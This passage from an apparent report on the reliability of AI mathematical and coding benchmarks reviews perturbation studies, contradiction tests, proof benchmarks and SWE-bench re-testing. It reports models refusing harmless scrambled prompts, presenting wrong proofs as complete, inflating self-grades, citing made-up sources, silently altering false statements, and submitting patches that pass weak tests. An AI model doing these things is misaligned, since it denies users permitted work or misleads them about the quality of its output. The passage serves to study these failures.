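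At scores this high, mistakes in the answer key begin to matter. One question is about the cost of filling a flower bed 111 feet long with flowers that are a foot wide and have 1.5 feet between them. Pat already owns 17 flowers, and each new one costs $6. The key gives $342, which pays for 57 more flowers, but the resulting 74 would fit only if flowers had no width. Haiku kept answering about $162, which Kutakh counts as a failure to understand the problem. Both answers are wrong. Exactly 45 flowers fit, so Pat needs 28 more, which cost $168.

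#### How to count a drop

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses when the numbers in a question are changed. They used a language model to work out the formula behind each GSM8K question and choose new numbers, then used a program to calculate the new answer.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Reported drop | Difference between the two scores |
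|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 7.2 points |

The reported drops start from 100% because Barker and colleagues altered only questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. But the other two models had not necessarily solved those questions. The last column isn't a fair comparison either, because the questions GPT-OSS could solve are probably easier than average, so the real losses may be larger than the column shows.

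A baseline of 100% is misleading even for GPT-OSS. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each question and researchers keep only the questions it solved, it will score about 90% when asked them again, an apparent drop of 10 points although nothing has changed. To avoid this, researchers would have to run the original questions a second time and compare the score on the altered questions with the new score.

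Barker and colleagues could also produce altered versions they trusted for only 39% of the GSM8K questions, and most of their checks were automatic. On two collections of shorter and more regular questions, no model's reported drop exceeded 3.4 points.

### Problems that need a new method

For MATH-Perturb, twelve PhD students altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. For each problem, they wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it doesn't. They changed as few words as possible and made sure that each variant's answer differed from the original. The models tested could not use a computer.

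| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two strongest models performed almost the same on the simple variants as on the originals. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had clearly memorised some problems. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7% to 8% of their simple variants. On the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 7% to 8% of the simple variants.

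All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. Some of this must be because the new problems are harder, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out. The students sometimes raised the degree of a polynomial, or made a number so large that trying every case was no longer practical, so even a careful solver without bad habits would lose points.

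Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong solutions to problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied. Each estimate is based on 20 errors, so o1-mini's true share could be from about 19% to 64%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made such a mistake in the version of the round-table problem with a set speaking order. It correctly wrote that the three speakers must sit in consecutive seats, but then gave the original problem's answer, 1/12, although the second speaker now also has to sit in the middle. It was wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and three of those ten mistakes were of this kind.

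In another case, the original problem asked for all solutions, while the changed version used a new equation and asked for only the smallest. o1-mini correctly worked out that the new equation holds for n = 10 and n = 13, but gave both numbers as its answer. The model made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts.

A worked example can cause the same trouble. When Huang and colleagues showed the models the original problem and its solution, the large commercial models solved many hard variants they had previously got wrong, but began to fail on many others they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. An agent that looks up a similar problem on the web runs the same risk.

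Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a brute-force search solves many of these problems. A short loop would find n = 10, so the results probably overstate how often an agent with a computer would fail. The models tested are also old. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 96.4% on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard for problems from the same collection, and Vals AI no longer runs that test on new models because scores are so high. But that score is for original problems, so it doesn't measure how newer models would do on the hard variants.

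### A triangle with a hidden coincidence

Changing only the numbers in a problem can make a method invalid. One example is a problem from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) prints it as a template with the side lengths left blank.

In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle B meets AC at X. A circle passes through A, B and X. Another point Y on this circle is as far from C as X is, and the line XY meets BC at E. The task is to write the length BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n.

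The angle bisector divides AC so that

$$CX = \frac{BC\cdot CA}{BC+AB}.$$

The line CA cuts the circle at X and A. The line CB cuts it at B and at a second point, B′. For every line through C that cuts the circle, the product of the distances from C to the two crossing points is the same, so $CB\cdot CB' = CX\cdot CA$ and

$$CB' = \frac{CA^2}{BC+AB}.$$

X and Y also lie on a second circle, which has its centre at C and radius CX. Since E is on the line through the two points where the circles cross, the corresponding product for E is the same for both circles:

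$$CE^2-CX^2=(CE-CB)(CE-CB'), \qquad\text{so}\qquad CE=\frac{CB\cdot CB'+CX^2}{CB+CB'}.$$

Suppose BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39. Then CB′ is 126²/147, which is exactly 108. The points B and B′ coincide, so the circle only touches BC at B instead of crossing it. A solver who notices this can use a shorter formula:

$$BE=\frac{BC^2-CX^2}{2\,BC}.$$

Both formulas give BE = 702/49 and the answer 751. But the short formula works only if CA² = BC(BC + AB), which is rarely true. If the sides are 100, 120 and 40, the circle crosses the line BC a second time, about 2.9 units beyond B.

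| BC, CA, AB | BE by the full method | Answer | BE by the short formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 126, 39 | 702/49 | 751 | 702/49 | 751 |
| 100, 120, 40 | 6500/497 | 6997 | 650/49 | 699 |

This example is hypothetical. It is a case of underspecification, because the two formulas give the same result for the first triangle. The mistake would also be easy to miss, since the two lengths in the second triangle are 13.08 and 13.27, and even a careful drawing would hardly show the difference.

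*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a real error of a similar kind. In a question about random fields, a model assumed that one probability measure was equivalent to a simpler, well-known one. The question concerned three dimensions, where this assumption is false. The model presented the assumption as a fundamental result, without proof or citation, and reasoned correctly from it to a wrong answer.

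The template has a flaw that could cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. Its program finds the fraction m/n by trying denominators up to 999. If CA is 121 instead of 120, the correct length is 826500/66829. The program can't find this fraction, so it would store a wrong answer. Anyone who generates problems automatically has to check for cases like this.

### Changing only the text

If a change to a problem's text keeps the mathematics and the answer the same, harder mathematics can't explain a lower score. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Some leave the text readable, for example by putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others spell each word backwards, so that "prime number" becomes "emirp rebmun", mix two problems together letter by letter, or write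 the text back and forth across a grid. Except in the "not not" version, the prompt includes an explanation of the change and an instruction to undo it before solving the problem.

The frontier models other than Claude were largely unaffected. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process most of the scrambled prompts, which is a loud failure rather than a silent one. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the prompts as attempts to get around its rules. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost up to 54% on average.

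Some of the open models' failures were loud too. Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems written around the edge of a rectangle and wrote 27,000 tokens on average, close to the limit of 32,000, so many of its runs probably never reached an answer. Qwen3-30B got about 1% right when the text ran up and down the columns of a grid, but wrote only 13,000 tokens on average. At most about four in ten of those runs could have reached the limit, so most stopped on their own without a correct answer. Some of these may have been silent failures, but Golikov and colleagues don't count wrong answers separately.

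The test mostly measures how well a model can decode the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% of the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Tokens are often several letters long, so scattering the letters makes even familiar words hard to recognise. Golikov and colleagues could undo every change with a short Python script, and so could a coding agent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that ciphers and reversed text are not naturally occurring variations.

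In a further experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding step, put several ordinary problems in one prompt, and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they solved one problem alone, while the frontier models were less affected. This is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning, which could affect an agent during a long session.

#### More natural changes

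The AIMO challenge uses changes that are closer to what a user might write. Štefánik and colleagues give nine examples of how they affected accuracy:

| Problem | Model | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480182 (the triangle) | GPT-5.2 | New wording | 100% → 60% |
| 349493 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% → 30% |
| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | Typing errors | 60% → 30% |
| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% → 20% |
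| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% → 20% |
| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics in a new setting | 60% → 10% |
| 71beb6 | GPT-OSS 120B | Expert changes that keep the answer | 70% → 20% |
| bbd91e | Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% → 10% |
| a1d40b | Qwen3-8B | No solution | 100% → 10% |

These examples show that even strong models can have large drops, but not how common the drops are. Štefánik and colleagues present them as evidence that their changes can mislead models, so they may have picked the most striking ones. Four of the nine rows come from one problem. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three would happen by luck almost one time in five, but luck can't explain a fall from ten to one.

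Entrants in the challenge predict which correct answers are fragile. The organisers label an answer fragile if the model always solves the original problem and any one kind of change lowers the model's accuracy by at least 25 points (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*).

Judging a model by its largest drop in accuracy across several altered versions of a problem makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem whatever the wording, and happens to get the original right every time. If it then makes ten attempts at each of six altered versions, it has a 35% chance of getting seven or fewer right on at least one of them. It would then count as fragile even though the changes had no effect. More attempts per version would make this less likely.

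The effect of a change also depends on the problems. In a sample of olympiad problems, Ishraq and colleagues found that each surface change caused the largest drop in at most 10% of cases. On problems from MATH, however, moving the same mathematics to a new setting lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved. Because this effect is so large, it would be worth checking whether some rewrites accidentally changed the mathematics.

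### Problems with no solution

In the olympiad sample, whether an answer counted as fragile depended most often on a change that left the problem with no solution. This change was the deciding one in 43% of cases across eight systems, though only seven problems were suitable for this analysis.

One problem of this kind would ask for BE in a triangle with sides BC = 100, CA = 120 and AB = 15. No such triangle exists, because AB and BC together are shorter than CA. But these lengths satisfy the conditions printed with the AIMO template, and its program would calculate a length of about 3.94 and return an answer. A model that applied the formulas without checking whether the triangle exists would make the same mistake.

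*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes how to make such problems from AIME questions. A language model first plans where to insert a contradiction and how it will work. In a second stage, a model receives the new problem and the plan, and checks that the problem can't be solved. The plan makes this check easier because the model doesn't have to find the contradiction itself. People then check the final test set by hand.

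Ishraq and colleagues tested two small models on 164 human-checked, contradictory versions of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts. In 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem, which is a silent failure. Qwen3.5-4B instead used up its 16,000-token limit without declining the problem in 79% of its attempts. A user would notice that, but would not necessarily know why it happened.

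Part of the explanation may be that competition problems nearly always have a solution. Assuming so is a good shortcut for a contestant, and a model trained on such problems has little reason to learn otherwise, but questions from real users may have no answer. A model might also take the contradiction for a misprint and answer the question it thinks the author meant. That could be helpful if the model mentioned the misprint, but without a warning the user can't tell that the question was faulty.

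Familiarity with a problem seems to make contradictions in it harder to spot. Ishraq and colleagues took 177 olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B had solved twice and made two contradictory versions of each. The prompt now allowed the model to decline, and the limit was 32,000 tokens. They measured familiarity by how well the model could predict each problem's text.

| Familiarity of the problem | Contradictions noticed |
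|---|---|
| Most familiar fifth | 23% |
| Second fifth | 25% |
| Middle fifth | 34% |
| Fourth fifth | 46% |
| Least familiar fifth | 39% |

One explanation is that a model checks a problem's conditions less carefully when it recognises the problem. If so, memory can cause silent failures as well as raise scores. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, and differences in problem length account for part of the pattern. The model also ran out of tokens in 40% of attempts on the most familiar problems, compared with 24% on the least familiar, so it may sometimes have been cut off before it could report the contradiction.

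## Performance on new mathematics

An altered problem still resembles the original, which may be in the model's training data. A problem from a competition held after the model was trained can't be in that data, so the model has to solve it without remembering the answer. Balunovic and colleagues tested over 50 models this way on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Their results confirmed that contamination had affected scores on older benchmarks.

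### Proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Reasoning models did very badly on the best-known early test of proof writing. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof competition for the country's best high-school students. Each model tried each problem four times, and two of four expert graders independently marked each solution out of seven points.

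The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models, including Claude 3.7 and o1-pro, each scored 2.0 or less and together produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Three of the four best models came out after the problems were public, so their training data may have included some solutions. On competitions that require only a numerical answer, leading models were by then doing about as well as the best human contestants.

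Problem 5 shows why the two kinds of competition gave such different results. It asks for all positive integers k for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for every positive integer n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. That rules out every odd k. A few more cases suggest that every even k works, which is true, so a contestant can guess the answer in minutes. The difficult part is proving that even values of k work for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem.

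Petrov and colleagues found that models often tried a few small cases and then asserted without proof that the pattern held in general. This shortcut is useful when only the answer counts. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave 2 as its final answer. They attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

Nearly all these failures were silent. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete proofs. In two notable exceptions, o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Other models did not reliably detect the errors either. When o3-mini graded the solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave its own attempts 19.5 points instead of 0.9.

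Six problems are a small sample, and they were hard. The models had also been trained heavily on finding answers and probably much less on writing proofs, so writing proofs may have been more unfamiliar to them than the mathematics.

### Later competitions

A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, according to Dekoninck and colleagues. Three language models graded the solutions and human experts reviewed every one. The difficulty of the problems may have changed somewhat, but that can't explain a rise from 30% to 98%. Some other leading models had improved less. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0% on the same problems.

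The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows the same change. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, equivalent to five complete solutions out of six. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, scored all 42 points, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei's system also got a perfect score, according to *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026).

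Huawei entered an agent built for competitions rather than a general-purpose model, according to a Chinese trade-press article, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (钟, 2026). The agent can go back to check intermediate results and use tools for algebra and geometric drawing. Its perfect score is good evidence of what AI can do on olympiad problems, but weaker evidence of how well an ordinary model handles unfamiliar work.

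Dekoninck and colleagues have retired their competition benchmarks, partly because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. They now take their questions from research.

### Questions from new research

Each edition of the ArXivMath benchmark consists of final-answer questions based on recently published mathematics papers. Since August 2026 it has focused on papers that settle open questions. For 25 of the 57 questions in the August edition, nobody knew the answer before the paper came out. Models can run programs but have no internet access.

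| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |

The models are unlikely to have achieved these scores by remembering the papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model almost always scores about the same on editions from before and after its release.

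In one problem from an earlier edition, a familiar pattern led models to a wrong answer. The problem concerns networks of one-way arrows in which each point touches at most four arrows. The task is to find the smallest share of points that, in any such network, is enough to break every loop if the right points are deleted. The answer is 3/7, because there is a network of seven points in which three must be deleted. In 90% of attempts, the models answered 2/5. They got this from a simpler network, in which five points are all joined to one another, and assumed that no other network required deleting a larger share.

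Many of these answers came with false support. Gemini 3 Flash usually attributed the result to a 1988 proof by Speckenmeyer, who studied such networks in the 1980s but never proved this. GPT-5.2 usually called it a known result. Even the attempts that found 3/7 did not correctly prove that no network needs more.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors were in the human solutions. If these problems are representative of well-defined calculations of this kind, a score of 49 out of 50 implies a true success rate between about 89% and 99.9%.

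*TheoPhysEval* checks only final results. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes problems that change the theoretical conditions of published work. The remaining failures there involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra.

In First Proof, mathematicians give AI systems unpublished research problems, and experts grade the complete proofs. The best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Scores on final-answer tests are higher, but those tests covered different problems and models, so the gap doesn't measure how often a correct answer comes with a flawed proof.

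### Open problems

The strongest evidence that AI can go beyond its training data comes from its solutions to previously unsolved problems. In September 2026, OpenAI settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down under a smooth outside force. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered another AI proof, which human experts had already worked through.

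In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

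These proofs were new, so no model could have memorised them. The results rule out the strong claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. They are much weaker evidence of how well a model does when it works alone on an unfamiliar problem.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge's work with Claude took months of repeated, expert-guided effort. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Some months earlier, Anthropic had described a failed attempt at the same problem that still raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from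 at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

Expert guidance isn't always necessary. Torres also reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of successes without knowing how many problems the models tried.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one of the few systems for which counts of both successes and failures are available. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36, and fell short on the remaining eight. Reporting only the 23 improvements would have made the system look much more reliable. These results date from 2025, and newer systems would probably do better.

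### Many attempts with a reliable checker

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. A user who asks a model one question is in a very different position. Suppose a single attempt at a hard problem has a probability $p$ of producing a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

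$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, a single attempt almost certainly fails, but at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds with a probability of 99.995%. A perfect checker then picks out a correct proof. If every attempt fails, the checker accepts nothing, so the user can see the failure. Without a checker, a user who makes a single attempt gets a wrong proof 999 times in 1,000, and it may look entirely convincing.

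A fairly good checker isn't enough. Suppose it accepts every correct proof and also accepts a wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\varepsilon}.$$

Only 9% of the accepted proofs are correct if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, compared with 99.9% if it is one in a million. A human reader who catches 99% of errors would be very useful for checking a model that is usually right, but would be overwhelmed by the output of a long search for a rare success. Automatic checking in Lean makes such a search practical.

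Real attempts are not independent. Agents in a team can build on one another's partial results, which helps, but they can also all overlook the same thing. Petrov and colleagues noticed that a model often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem. If $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is zero, even ten thousand attempts will fail.

A search of this kind also needs a statement that a computer can check. Dekoninck and colleagues limit their ArXivLean benchmark to theorems whose proofs people could reasonably write in Lean. Without this selection, models score close to zero. One theorem in the March 2026 edition is that certain highly symmetric networks always contain a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The published proof takes up almost all of a 17-page paper, and no model came close to even a convincing sketch of it.

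### What makes a problem new

"New" can mean several things in these tests. The 2026 USAMO problems were new because nobody had published them before. But they were meant for students who had practised a well-known collection of techniques, and models can train on decades of similar problems. In Koh and colleagues' mixture of domains, a new olympiad problem is a new example from a familiar domain. Solving it shows that the model can choose and combine techniques without remembering the answer, which is more than Zhao and colleagues' small models could do with letter puzzles.

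Research questions are further from familiar material. For the original version of ArXivMath, Dekoninck and colleagues removed questions whose answers a model could have inferred from earlier work. A model can still become familiar with the type of question, as with bug-repair tasks, and score higher after practice. They made almost 6,000 similar questions from older papers and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on another model's answers to them. Its score on newer questions rose by 2.8 percentage points, and it became 10.6 points better at telling true statements from false ones.

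An open problem is new in a stronger sense because nobody knew its solution, but the methods used to solve it may be old. Torres quotes a number theorist who says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Anthropic credits decades of research by mathematicians for its improved bound. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert could have found any one of AlphaEvolve's results with a few months of work.

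The origins of the Navier–Stokes proof are disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces that work to a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI has denied the allegations about the proof's origins, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If the agents started from an existing plan, they still had to carry it out but did not have to find it.

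These achievements are still real, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but a model can solve an open problem without going far from its training distribution. A problem that requires combining well-documented methods could be easier for a model than a small one that depends on an undocumented convention. The Riemann proof therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to guess correctly what a company's internal library is supposed to do.

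### Proofs of false statements

Asking a model to prove something false is a simple way to look for silent failures, because any claimed proof must be wrong. *BrokenMath* (2025) did this with theorems from advanced competitions. A language model turned each theorem into a plausible false statement, and an expert checked the result. Models were more likely to accept the false version when they had trouble with the original problem. Several remedies reduced how often models accepted false statements, but none eliminated the problem.

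Dekoninck and colleagues built BrokenArXiv to repeat the test with research mathematics. In one of its puzzles, each point of a network has a lamp that starts on, and pressing a lamp toggles it and its neighbours. The false statement describes the networks in which pressing every lamp is the only way to turn them all off. One of its conditions is that the network has an odd number of *perfect matchings*, ways of dividing the points into connected pairs.

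A square with a lamp at each corner disproves the statement. Pressing all four lamps switches each one three times, which turns it off, and no other combination turns them all off. But a square has two perfect matchings, an even number. Almost all models found this counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 "proved" the false statement in one of its four attempts and quietly corrected it in two others, so it properly warned the user only once.

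GPT-5.4 led the published ranking for the March 2026 edition with a score of 36.6%. Even when allowed to disprove the statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged only 61% of the false ones correctly, compared with 81% of the true ones.

#### Rates for current models

The newest editions use conjectures and predictions that a recent paper has refuted. A response gets 3 points for pointing out that the statement is false and 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof of the original statement. It gets 1 point for silently changing the statement and none for claiming to prove the original. A response that changes the statement also gets at most 1 point if the new version still contradicts the paper's result.

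GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported that it could not prove the statement in the other 91. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a proof in 2 of 106 responses.

For the other models, the score gives a lower limit on the number of bad responses. Every response that avoids both lowest grades earns at least 2 of the 3 points. If a share $f$ of responses score 0 or 1, the overall score $s$ is therefore at least $2(1-f)/3$, and

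$$f \ge 1-\tfrac{3}{2}s.$$

| Model | Score, September 2026 | Responses with 0 or 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.7% | no lower limit above zero |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.5% | at least 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.5% | at least 23% |
| Muse Wonder | 41.5% | at least 38% |
| Qwen3.8 | 33.0% | at least 50% |
| Grok 4.7 | 27.7% | at least 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | at least 60% |

The right-hand column follows from the scores and the formula, and the true shares may be higher. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched a human's on 95 of 100 sampled responses. The rates are probably lower for ordinary false statements, because experts had taken many of these conjectures seriously until someone refuted them. But the differences between models are large. Gemini 4 Argon answered 88% of the September ArXivMath questions correctly, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 92%,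 yet it was far more likely to present a false statement as proved or to alter it silently. Mathematical ability and reliable reporting evidently do not always improve together.

A model could avoid all false proofs by never claiming a proof, so Dekoninck and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true versions of the September statements. It claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 responses, admitted that its proof was incomplete in 34, and rejected the statement in 2. So if half of a user's statements are true, about 97% of the model's claimed proofs (70 of 72) will be of true statements. If only one in ten is true, that share falls to about 80%, even though the model behaves the same way. A claimed proof of a true statement may also contain a mistake, which this test does not detect.

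The two false proofs and the two rejections of a true statement all came from the same question. In each case GPT-6.1 Sol relied on a published theorem from 1996, which the new paper had refuted with a counterexample.

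## Checking again the answers that passed

The 1996 theorem that misled GPT-6.1 Sol looked sound until someone found a counterexample. Similarly, a patch that passes a benchmark's hidden tests counts as correct until someone finds an untested input on which it fails.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of fault in benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A benchmark lacks *outcome validity* if its grader accepts failed work or rejects successful work. It lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the skill being tested, or can't succeed even with it. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found each kind of fault in seven. For example, τ-bench, a test of customer service, includes impossible requests such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that always sent an empty reply passed 38% of the airline tasks and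 beat an agent built on GPT-4o.

A program can pass many tests despite an obvious error. For example, the function relu returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a program that always returns 0 passes every test with a negative input. In KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics chips, Zhu and colleagues found that gaps in the random tests had raised agents' scores by 31 points.

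### Running the rest of the project's tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something tested in another file and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' test files on three agents' accepted patches from SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

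Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch and asks it for a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, because a bug report can leave details open, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong and that the scores are about 6 points too high.

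One of the wrong patches is for sympy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates for every point, even (1, 2), because its check for imaginary numbers was faulty. The gold patch repairs the check. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the error but also makes sympy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

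### Writing tests to catch wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further and wrote new tests for all of SWE-bench Verified. Its system has two stages, and both rely mainly on GPT-5.

In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests for unusual cases. It then revises any test that requires an incidental detail of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of these lines that the existing tests never run.

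A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. In the second stage, GPT-5 therefore tries to write a wrong patch that passes the original tests. One astropy task concerns data files that mark a missing value with the word NO, in any mix of capital and small letters. GPT-5 wrote a patch that recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the original tests. Three language models vote on whether such a patch behaves differently from the gold patch. If it does, GPT-5 adds a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong one fails. If the two patches are equivalent and the new one fails the tests, GPT-5 loosens the tests. The models' verdicts agreed with a human's on 98 of 100 sampled patches.

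#### The "Save as new" button

Django's administration pages have a button called "Save as new", which copies the current record. Copying adds a record, so the button should appear for users who have permission to add records. The old code instead checked for permission to change them. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet added the right condition but kept the old one as well:

| User may add | User may change | Old code | Agent's patch | Correct |
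|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Yes | No | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| No | Yes | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| No | No | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The patch fixes the third row but leaves the second wrong. It passed because the original tests never included a user who is allowed to add records but not change them. A developer reading the patch would see a new check for permission to add, in the right place, but the button would be missing for some users.

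### How many accepted patches were wrong

Yu and colleagues collected the passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent, TRAE, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. It had originally failed 106 of the 500 tasks, and it failed 83 more under the new tests, so the original tests had missed 44% of its failures.

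Yu and colleagues manually sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. In 47, the logic was wrong, as with the "Save as new" button. Another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Most of the rest mishandled data types or extreme values, such as an empty list.

The next table covers models that all ran in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The last two columns follow from the two scores.

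| Model | Original tests | New tests | Accepted patches that the new tests rejected | Failures that the original tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% | 32% |
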